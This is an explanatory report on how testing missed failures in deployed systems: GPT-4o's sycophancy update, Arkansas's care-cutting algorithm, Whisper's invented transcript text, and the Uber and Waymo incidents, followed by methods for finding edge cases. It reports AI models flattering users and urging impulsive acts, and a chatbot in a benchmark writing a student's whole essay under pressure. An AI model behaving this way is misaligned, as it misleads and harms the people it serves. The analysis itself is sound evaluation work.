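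Ten people recruited through professional contacts can't represent the industry, and three of them worked at universities or a civil society group. The interviewers also showed them charts of the gaps before asking for explanations, which may have encouraged them to offer theories along with first-hand knowledge. Still, employees have little to gain from saying that commercial incentives limit their own companies' testing, so it is notable when they do.

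Older evidence also suggests that teams gave this work low priority. In a survey for *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), 36% of respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all, and 21% said their team prioritised it "a lot" or "a great deal". In interviews, practitioners said they looked for security risks in advance but investigated unfairness mainly after a customer complained. Many worked on fairness in their own time. They wanted numbers partly to persuade colleagues that a problem existed.

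### A warning without a number

A company with plenty of staff and several kinds of tests can still discount a warning about a problem that nobody has measured. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

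OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. During training, the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and highly rated answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's memory and data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

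Before the release, the company had three main sources of evidence about the model's behaviour:

| Source | What it found |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts and no live users | Results generally looked good, including on behaviour |
| An A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results | The users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model | Some said that it "felt" slightly off |

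None of the offline tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for a while, and its published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged sycophancy. It was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users.

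OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because users had responded well to it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test measured users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use, but not how the conversations affected their lives. It still looks like strong evidence because it included real users and a comparison group. The update had trained the model partly on users' approval, and once a model has learned to win approval, more approval is poor evidence that it helps people. The average rating could also have hidden a few users in distress.

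Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated and A/B tests over its expert testers. This is fair, but easier to see in hindsight. The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they object to half of all updates, one more objection is little reason to cancel a release.

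OpenAI could have delayed the update instead of cancelling it or ignoring the testers. The delay would have given it time to ask them what felt wrong and write a test for it. A warning too vague to settle a decision may still justify a closer look, especially when the product has hundreds of millions of users and the delay would be short.

Within eight days of the update's release, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would let qualitative evidence of problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These promises address the right weakness, but they will be tested the next time the judgment of OpenAI's testers conflicts with the company's metrics.

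### Problems that appear only in use

Developers can reasonably reply to some of this criticism that they can't run a test nobody knows how to design, and that some effects emerge only when many people use a system in ways its developers did not expect. In the interviews by Reuel and colleagues, a university researcher who develops evaluations said that biases depend heavily on context and "there are no evals for them". An evaluator at a company said that designing new methods is extremely time-consuming. OpenAI argues that its tests can't predict every problem, and that real use helps it notice subtle changes in tone or style. It says that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

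The reply is strongest where researchers lack a method. Reuel and colleagues accept this explanation for privacy and for the working conditions of data labellers. It is less convincing where developers once reported something and then stopped, as several did with environmental cost. It also doesn't fully excuse the sycophancy update. OpenAI had no finished test, but it knew about the risk and had written down that the model should not behave this way. It could have described a bad plan to the old and new versions and counted how often each one praised it. Such a test would have been imperfect, but it would not have required an agreed measure of sycophancy.

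Waiting for problems to appear in use also works better for some people than for others. ChatGPT's users could see its replies and complain, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. But a patient whom the cost model ranked too low wouldn't have been offered a place in the programme, and might never have known there was a score to complain about. That failure came to light only because outside researchers obtained the model's scores and compared them with patients' health.

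## Who has been missed, and what happened to them?

Disabled people in Arkansas would almost certainly have noticed when an algorithm cut their home care, unlike the patients whom the cost model ranked too low.

### Home care in Arkansas

ARChoices is an Arkansas programme that pays aides to help disabled people on low incomes wash, dress and eat, so that they can live at home instead of in a nursing home. Nurses used to visit people and use their professional judgment to set each person's weekly hours of care. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, according to KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in-home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*. An assessor recorded a person's symptoms and conditions, and the software used about 60 of these items to sort the person into a group with a set number of hours.

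*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), an article from The Verge, traces the method to InterRAI, a non-profit coalition of health researchers. Its president, Brant Fries, began developing such algorithms for nursing homes in the 1980s, and health services in nearly half of US states used the coalition's tools. This is some evidence that the general approach was reasonable. But Arkansas used a software company's version of the algorithm, and experience in other states couldn't show whether that version worked correctly.

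Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and had advanced dementia, relied on aides while her son was at work. The new system cut her care from 46 to 35 hours a week, and 47% of the people in the programme lost hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, lost 43% of his care. Neither person's health had improved, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Legal Aid Files Lawsuit Against DHS* (2016).

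In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who represented them, describes people lying in their own waste, developing bed sores because nobody turned them over, and missing medical appointments. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme faced cuts. De Liban was their advocate, and we can't tell from his account how many of the 4,000 came to serious harm, but one would expect these effects when someone who can't get out of bed loses several hours of help.

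Some of the cuts were mistakes. During the federal trial, De Liban asked Fries to work through Jacobs's assessment, and the state then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The Verge reported that the software company had installed a version that did not account for diabetes-related problems. The company had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

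De Liban also told The Verge about an assessor who recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The answer was literally correct, but the question was meant to help identify people who might need help, and the software could not distinguish a missing foot from a healthy one. A nurse free to use her own judgment would probably not have made this mistake. This is a single reported case, and unlike the coding errors, it could have happened even if the software worked exactly as its designers intended.

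The people affected won twice in court, both times on procedural grounds, and neither ruling decided how many hours of care a person with cerebral palsy needs. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the state to restore Jacobs's hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for the change, and the state promised to fix its notices for everyone. Seven other people then sued in state court, arguing that the state had hidden the algorithm from public input (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Seven Individuals With Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight*, 2017). In 2018 the court struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice.

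Arkansas only partly fixed the problem. In 2019 it began using a simpler system that still relied on algorithms. *Medicaid Home-Based Care* reports that this system found 30% of the people in the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. Arkansas Online's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts* describes a lawsuit by Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukaemia. The state cut her care from 33 to 24 hours a week even though she had already appealed, and according to the lawsuit, she had to skip about one meal a day.

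### Invented sentences in Whisper's transcripts

Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022, along with tests in which it transcribed speech more accurately than competing systems. Developers usually measure this with the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S+I+D}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of words a person said, and $S$, $I$ and $D$ are the numbers of words the system substituted, inserted and deleted. A lower rate is better.

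In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for hallucinations, which are whole phrases or sentences in a transcript that nobody said. They used recorded interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group without it. They cut the interviews into 13,140 recordings of about one sentence each and transcribed them with Whisper in April and May 2023.

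The invented text usually changed from one run to the next. For example, when a speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, Whisper added part of a recipe, and a different one a month later. The researchers therefore looked for recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said, then checked them by hand. This method misses inventions that were the same in both runs, so the true rate was probably higher than the 1.4% they found.

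| | Speakers with aphasia | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 5,335 | 7,805 |
| Recordings with invented text | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Average share of a recording without speech | 41% | 15% |
| Failed recordings that failed again in December 2023 | 9 of 92 | 3 of 95 |

In 38% of the transcripts with invented text, the invented text was potentially harmful. Some included violence, such as a "blood-soaked stroller" in a story about rescuing a cat. Others included a made-up relative or illness, or a line thanking viewers for watching. An employer or doctor who read such a transcript could easily believe the speaker had said these things, whereas an ordinary mistake, such as "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", is easy to recognise.

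Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses were part of the cause. During a long pause, the model receives only background noise, but it may produce plausible text anyway. Recordings with longer pauses had more invented text, even after the researchers accounted for age, education and other differences. By their estimates, the 26-percentage-point difference in silence between the two groups would raise the odds of invented text by about 28%. But pauses are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Among speakers with aphasia, recordings with invented text were only slightly more silent on average than the others (42.4% versus 40.6%).

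#### Why the word error rate did not reveal the problem

Suppose a test has 1,000 recordings of 15 words each, and a system adds an invented ten-word sentence to 14 of them. The 140 extra words raise the word error rate by $140/15{,}000$, or less than one percentage point. The rate would rise by the same amount if the system misheard 140 harmless words.

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains that the word error rate compares a transcript with the words someone said. The rate is calculated by dividing by the number of words spoken, so it is undefined for a recording with no speech, however much text the system produces. A test set made up only of speech avoids this problem, but it leaves out the recordings most likely to reveal that the system invents text.

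The word error rate could still have shown that people with aphasia got worse transcripts. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial systems, including Whisper, using transcripts from October 2023. In every system, the word error rate was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia than for the control group. Whisper ranked third best for people with anomic aphasia (a mild form) but worst for those with global aphasia (the most severe), a difference that an average over everyone with aphasia would have hidden.

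Mei and colleagues also confirmed 56 cases in which Whisper made up text, 53 of them in recordings of people with aphasia. They found no such cases in the other five systems. The test had more than twice as many recordings of people with aphasia as of the control group, but this explains only a small part of the difference between the two groups.

The same paper cites Associated Press reporting that a medical tool built on Whisper had transcribed more than 7 million doctor visits. Many patients could therefore have had false statements in their records, but these figures don't show how many did or whether any received the wrong treatment as a result.

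#### How current systems do

After OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had failed that spring failed again in December. Nine of the 12 were from people with aphasia and three were from the control group, so the update may have helped the control group more, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

The problem persisted in 2026. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes Whisper as the system developers still run, regardless of rankings, and notes that they have trained other speech models on its transcripts. Several groups have tested Whisper on recordings that contain no speech, so any text it produces is an error. Its large-v3 model produced text for 40.3% of the recordings in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) and for 86.88% of those in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden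 Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026).

The two figures differ so much that neither should count as Whisper's general failure rate. They also come from recordings of noise, music or other sounds, so they cannot be compared directly with the 1.4% for recordings of speech.

Koenecke and colleagues found no invented text in transcripts from competing products and considered the problem specific to OpenAI at the time. Other companies' models now have it too. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), versions of three recent speech models, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR, produced text for 25% to 29% of recordings that contained only noise, compared with 4.5% for the researchers' own model.

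Researchers have found ways to reduce Whisper's hallucinations. Aparin and colleagues cut the rate from 86.88% to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. But these methods help a patient only if the company that makes the doctor's transcription tool adopts them, and tests on noise alone can't show how well they work for someone who pauses between words.

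### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

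| Seconds before the crash | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere, by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
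| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in time, but the software failed to predict her movement correctly. Its predictions depended on what it classified her as and where she had been. It normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was steadily crossing the road.

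The software also had no built-in assumption that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. After the delay, the software could not avoid a crash within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

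A better prediction even a little earlier could have saved her. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from her. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests it could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding the software's normal braking limits.

#### What Uber knew

By then, Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The employees supervising the cars told investigators they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber knew pedestrians did this and used motorised dummies on a closed course to train the employees for it, but its software made no allowance for such crossings.

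People also had a reason to cross there, because the brick design on the central strip looked like a path. Crossing there was illegal, and signs directed pedestrians to a crosswalk 380 feet away, but it was not extraordinary. The city counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch on one day in June 2018, though a nearby concert may have increased the number.

The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause of the crash. She had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

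This is a reasonable view of an unfinished system that depended on a human backup, but Uber had weakened that backup a few months earlier by reducing the staff in each car from two to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, its braking system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

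After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks, and to brake hard even when that could only reduce the impact. It put a second employee back in each car and kept Volvo's braking system on. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with the new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before it would have hit Herzberg, and it did not hit her. This is good evidence that Uber fixed the fault that killed her, but weaker evidence about other unusual situations, since the engineers knew which situation the software had to handle.

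### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's driverless cars have a much better safety record than Uber's test programme, but they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road.

The first federal inquiry began in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, which had cameras on its buses, documented 19 violations in its own records during the 2025–26 school year. In one of them, Claims Journal reports, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

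Waymo found a software fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then continue too soon. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. In December it filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

In a letter dated 20 November, the school district told the regulator that five incidents had happened that month after Waymo's software updates. The letter came three days after the final update, so some of the five may have happened before every car had it. The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools when pupils were arriving or leaving until the company could show that the problem was solved. According to Insurance Journal, Waymo refused.

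#### The wrong answer from a remote employee

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January 2026, well after the update. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached a stopped bus in Austin from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

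The software had correctly stopped and asked for help, as Koopman hopes a driverless car will do in a confusing situation. The failure came from the person who answered. A test of the software alone could have counted the encounter as a success. Selbst and colleagues describe this problem as the framing trap.

Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally that morning, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB is still investigating the cause of this and similar incidents in Austin.

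On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened its query into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The public does not know the total.

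This is clear evidence that the update did not eliminate the problem, but the update may still have helped. Only about three months of the school year had passed before the update, and the period since then may be much longer. To learn whether the cars improved, NHTSA would need to compare the number of violations per bus encountered before and after the update.

Waymo responded that it had received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and an authority acts on it.

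#### Fewer injuries and a dangerous fault

Waymo also has strong evidence that its cars are safe overall. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

The 82% figure is compatible with the school bus violations because it covers only injury crashes. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone endangers children but isn't counted. Even an injury would barely change the figure. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180. If the school bus fault then caused one crash that injured a child, Waymo would have 181 crashes, and its advantage would fall from 82% to 81.9%.

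In January 2026 Waymo made a separate claim about school buses, saying that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters every week and that it was "confident that our safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers". This could also be true, since human drivers pass stopped buses very often, as five did on 12 January. But checking the claim would require knowing what share of encounters end in a violation, for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on the same roads, and the company's statement gave neither figure.

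Even if Waymo is right on both counts, the recall was necessary, because a fault in shared software can repeat across thousands of cars, while a human driver who passes a bus makes one mistake. Who is at risk also matters, because average safety can improve for passengers and other drivers while children getting off a bus face a new danger. Koopman and Widen want companies to limit this kind of transfer of risk. Waymo could have reduced the danger immediately by accepting the district's request, which would have meant losing a few hours of service near schools each day.

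The school bus fault was one of several of its kind. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two more recalls on 30 November 2026, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for driving into closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled. One would expect such faults from a heavy tail of hazards.

### Which test would have caught each failure?

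The right test is easy to think of after a failure, so it is fairer to ask whether the organisation had the means and a reason to run it beforehand.

Uber had motorised dummies and a closed course, so it could have sent a dummy across the path of a car driven by the software. But an ordinary test of a person crossing away from a crosswalk might not have been enough. If the software had classified the dummy as a pedestrian throughout, it could have predicted the crossing correctly and passed. The test needed a dummy pushing a bicycle, an unfamiliar combination of familiar things. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, later ran this test on a standard Volvo, which either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

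Uber could also have found the fault without thinking of a bicycle. Its cars had recorded many trips, and engineers could have searched the recordings for objects whose classification kept changing, then checked whether the software had predicted their paths correctly. This would have exposed the general problem, which was that the software erased an object's history when its classification changed.

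The obvious test for Waymo is to park a school bus on a closed road with its lights on and its stop arm extended. The test would have to continue until the bus folded in its stop arm, because the fault behind the recall was that cars stopped and then continued too soon. Dummies representing children would have to cross at different moments. To have a chance of catching the mistake of 12 January, the test would also have to include remote employees working under normal conditions and unaware that they were being tested. School buses are common enough that Waymo had good reason to run this test before it carried passengers near schools.

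Whisper's fault would have taken the least work to find. OpenAI could have given the model recordings of silence and background noise and counted how often it produced any text. The correct transcript was always blank, so nobody would have needed to transcribe the recordings. To learn whether Whisper also invented text when people were talking, testers could have compared its transcripts with what the speakers had said. At a rate of 1.7%, about 175 recordings of people with aphasia would have given testers a 95% chance of finding at least one transcript with invented text. Such recordings already existed, although OpenAI would have needed permission to use them. A developer of medical transcription software had an especially strong reason to run this test, since many patients have trouble speaking.

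Arkansas could have run the algorithm alongside the nurses for a few months without changing anyone's care. Comparing the two sets of hours would have shown that about half the people in the programme stood to lose help, and nurses could then have visited those facing the largest cuts. The state could also have worked out the correct hours by hand for a few people with each condition common in the programme, including cerebral palsy and diabetes, and checked that the software gave the same results. The amputee's case was harder to anticipate, but a nurse could have noticed it by comparing the form with the person in front of her.

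These checks would probably have caught the coding errors. They might not have prevented the other cuts, since, according to De Liban, the state turned to algorithms partly to save money. An official with that aim might have concluded from the comparison that the nurses had been too generous. To count the cuts as a failure, the state would have had to decide how much care a person needs to live safely at home, then check whether people still received it. It also had a financial reason to check, because it estimated that caring for someone with severe disabilities cost nearly six times as much in a nursing home as in the community.

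## How can missed cases be found before release?

Before a release, a team has to look for failures without knowing what they are. Uber, for example, could have tested its car on a dummy pushing a bicycle, but only if someone had thought of that case. To find such cases, a team can use software to search the system's errors for patterns, have language models act as users, inspect the product from an imagined person's point of view, or ask affected people to test it.

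### Searching the errors for patterns

Automated subgroup search, also known as slice discovery, starts with a test that the team has already run. It doesn't need a record of who belongs to which group, so it suits problems like the chest X-rays, where nobody had labelled the patients without drains. The search has four steps:

1. A model turns each test case into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar cases get similar lists.
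2. Software groups cases that are close together and that the system often got wrong.
3. A person or a language model describes what the cases in each cluster have in common, such as "stop signs in snow".
4. The team collects new cases that fit the description and measures how often the system fails on them.

The description a team has after the third step may be convincing but still needs to be checked. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how often such descriptions are right. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran two search programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, on photographs of five kinds of object, including trains and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students looked at the resulting clusters, 20 photographs at a time, and described where they thought the model did badly. For comparison, the students also described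 random sets of the model's errors.

The researchers then gathered photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on those photographs than on that kind of object in general. By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's clusters were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only Domino was clearly better than the random errors.

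Clusters whose photographs clearly belonged together were no more trustworthy than the others. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all clusters. This makes sense because the programs look for errors. Suppose a model misses 10 of 200 trains in snow, which is no worse than its rate for other trains. A program that groups those ten photographs will make snow look like the problem, and a team that trusts the cluster might spend months collecting more photographs of trains in snow.

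People also saw different things in the same cluster. Three students described each cluster, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of them, including one where they agreed that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the clusters, they gave three different descriptions.

The search itself was quick, as each student described 12 sets of photographs in less than an hour. Checking the descriptions took more work, and the researchers had to drop 44 of the 180 because they could not find 15 photographs that fitted each one. The study therefore provides the least evidence about descriptions of rare things, which matter most for edge cases.

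Newer methods are designed to improve the clusters or automate the descriptions. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tests several ways to have a language model write the descriptions, including one that compares the questions a system got wrong with those it got right. *CB-SLICE* (2026) is designed to find narrower clusters, because a broad one can hide several problems. For example, a model that does badly on blond men may be failing on young men and on men with rosy cheeks for different reasons.

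The choice of embedding also affects how clear the clusters are. *FailureScope* (2026) tested 18 language models on 1,253 difficult tasks and found clearer clusters when it grouped the tasks by which models had failed them than by what the text was about. A task's subject may not show why a model fails it, since the same weakness can affect tasks that look nothing alike. However, this method requires results from multiple models, which a city that has bought one tool doesn't have.

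Researchers usually test programs that look for flaws on flaws they already know about. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), the standard tests mostly use whole-image classification and simplified misleading clues. Doing well on these tests is weak evidence that a program would find an unknown flaw in hospital records or benefit claims.

Clustering can't find failures on kinds of cases that the test left out. *ProbeLLM* (2026) partly addresses this by generating new questions from existing benchmarks, then clustering the ones a model gets wrong. Models with higher error rates had more clusters of failures (correlation 0.864). The paper treats this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways, though more errors could produce more clusters even if they were no more varied. Generated questions also need reliable answers, which are easier to get for arithmetic than for questions such as whether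 a family should have received housing benefit.

### Starting with unusual cases

Another approach is to find unusual cases first and then check the errors. Raman, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Centering the Margins*, took the idea from disability studies, where scholars argue that people further from a society's idea of normal face more obstacles. They applied it to models that websites use to detect toxic comments and decide what to remove. Such a model can fail people by leaving up abuse aimed at them, or by removing harmless comments that mention who they are.

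The researchers used 20,589 online comments that people had labelled for toxicity and for mentions of 24 demographic groups. A standard method called the local outlier factor then compared how crowded the data were around each comment and around its neighbours:

$$\text{outlier score} = \frac{\text{average density around the neighbours}}{\text{density around the comment}}$$

A score well above 1 means the comment is more isolated than its neighbours. The researchers marked the 5% of comments with the highest scores as outliers. They did this separately for unusual combinations of demographic groups and for unusual wording.

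Perspective, a toxicity detector made by Jigsaw, had a 70.4% higher squared error for the demographic outliers than for other comments when detecting attacks on someone's identity. The outliers mentioned 3.7 identities on average, compared with 1.5 for the rest. More than half of the comments about some groups, including Hindus, bisexual people and people with physical disabilities, were outliers. Checking one group at a time could miss a problem shared by people who belong to several small groups.

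The result did not hold for every model. RoBERTa did slightly better on the demographic outliers than on other comments, but its squared error was 35.2% higher for comments with unusual wording. A team that checked only the demographic outliers could have concluded that this model treated unusual cases fairly.

Finding demographic outliers requires detailed labels, and four to ten people had labelled each comment in this dataset. Searching for unusual wording takes much less work because it needs no demographic labels. In both cases the software marks 5% of the comments whether or not they have anything important in common, so someone still has to work out who is being harmed. The labels also describe the people a comment mentions, not the person who wrote it, so the study can't show whose comments a website would wrongly remove.

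### Simulated teenagers and adults

Language models can supply conversations that a team's test data lack. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, released in October 2026, is one of the largest attempts to do this. Experts proposed behaviours they thought would help or harm users, and the researchers took others from existing benchmarks. A language model drafted the criteria as behaviours a reader could recognise in a transcript, and the researchers' own experts revised them. Of the resulting 809 metrics, 460 describe something a chatbot should do, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe something it should avoid, such as using pet names.

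Another model wrote three scenarios for each metric, each with a version for a teenager aged 13 to 17 and one for an adult. Ten chatbots went through all of them, which gives

$$809 \times 3 \times 2 \times 10 = 48{,}540$$

conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns, with private instructions to push the chatbot towards failure. For instance, someone choosing between two courses might demand a decision and then bring up an approaching enrolment deadline. GPT-5.6 Luna read each finished conversation and judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

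| Chatbot | Showed the helpful behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 66.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 38.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% |
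| All ten | 68.7% | 53.1% |

The chatbots did worst on learning, where they avoided the harmful behaviour in only 16.3% of conversations. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for help with a psychology paper. Claude first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations, so a test that checked only for academic fraud might have missed the problem.

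Overall, the chatbots avoided harmful behaviour 2.7 percentage points more often with teenagers than with adults. But on one metric, they were 26.7 points less likely to give teenagers than adults small steps to try on their own. A school would want to know this despite the better average for teenagers.

#### How far to trust the scores

Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations. The automated judge's verdict matched the majority of them in 83.3% of cases. But on the four metrics that several experts rated, two experts gave the same verdict only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the metric. The experts also made 33 assessments of whether the example conversations properly tested a metric, and said yes in 20. The judge can therefore match the majority on a metric even if many experts would define that metric differently.

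Three of the ten chatbots tested were also used to run the test. Claude Opus 5 drafted the metrics, Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged every conversation, including its own. Luna and the related model Terra took the top two places for both helpful behaviour and avoiding harm. They may have performed best, but a judge that preferred its own style would produce the same ranking. Repeating the test with a judge from another company would help show which explanation is right.

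The percentages do not show how often these failures happen in ordinary use, because the simulated users pressed for them. They also measure what chatbots said, not how it affected people. The paper states this clearly, noting that passing a metric on agency does not show that users become more autonomous. The public website, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, less carefully describes the project as "measuring AI's impact on human well-being" and gives chatbots grades on an "AI Nutrition Label". The label shown in the paper gives GPT-5.6 Luna a B− overall but an F for promoting learning, which a parent looking for homework help would need to know.

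Simulated conversations are most useful for comparing versions of a chatbot on a known risk. OpenAI could have used them to measure the behavior that made its testers uneasy about GPT-4o before releasing the sycophantic update. They are less useful for discovering what real people will do. In the British medical trial, simulated users did better than people and poorly predicted where people went wrong. The scenarios in *ImpactBench* systematically varied only age, and its six-turn conversations are too short to show a dependence that develops over months. Such tests also leave out people whom a system judges without talking to them.

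### Walking through a product as someone else

A team can also inspect its own product step by step from an imagined user's point of view. GenderMag, short for Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier, is a method for doing this that focuses on five differences in how people solve problems. One of its imagined users, Abi, avoids risk, has less confidence with computers than her peers, and uses technology to get a task done. She reads everything before acting and prefers to learn by following a process. Another, Tim, is her opposite in all five respects. Women are on average closer to Abi than men are, though many people of either sex are a mixture. The assumption is that a product that works for both Abi and Tim will work for everyone between them.

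The team picks a goal, such as deciding whether to water a field, and lists the actions needed to reach it. At each step, the team asks whether Abi would think of the step, take the action, and then know she was making progress. If any answer is "no" or "maybe" because of one of her five traits, the team records an inclusivity bug.

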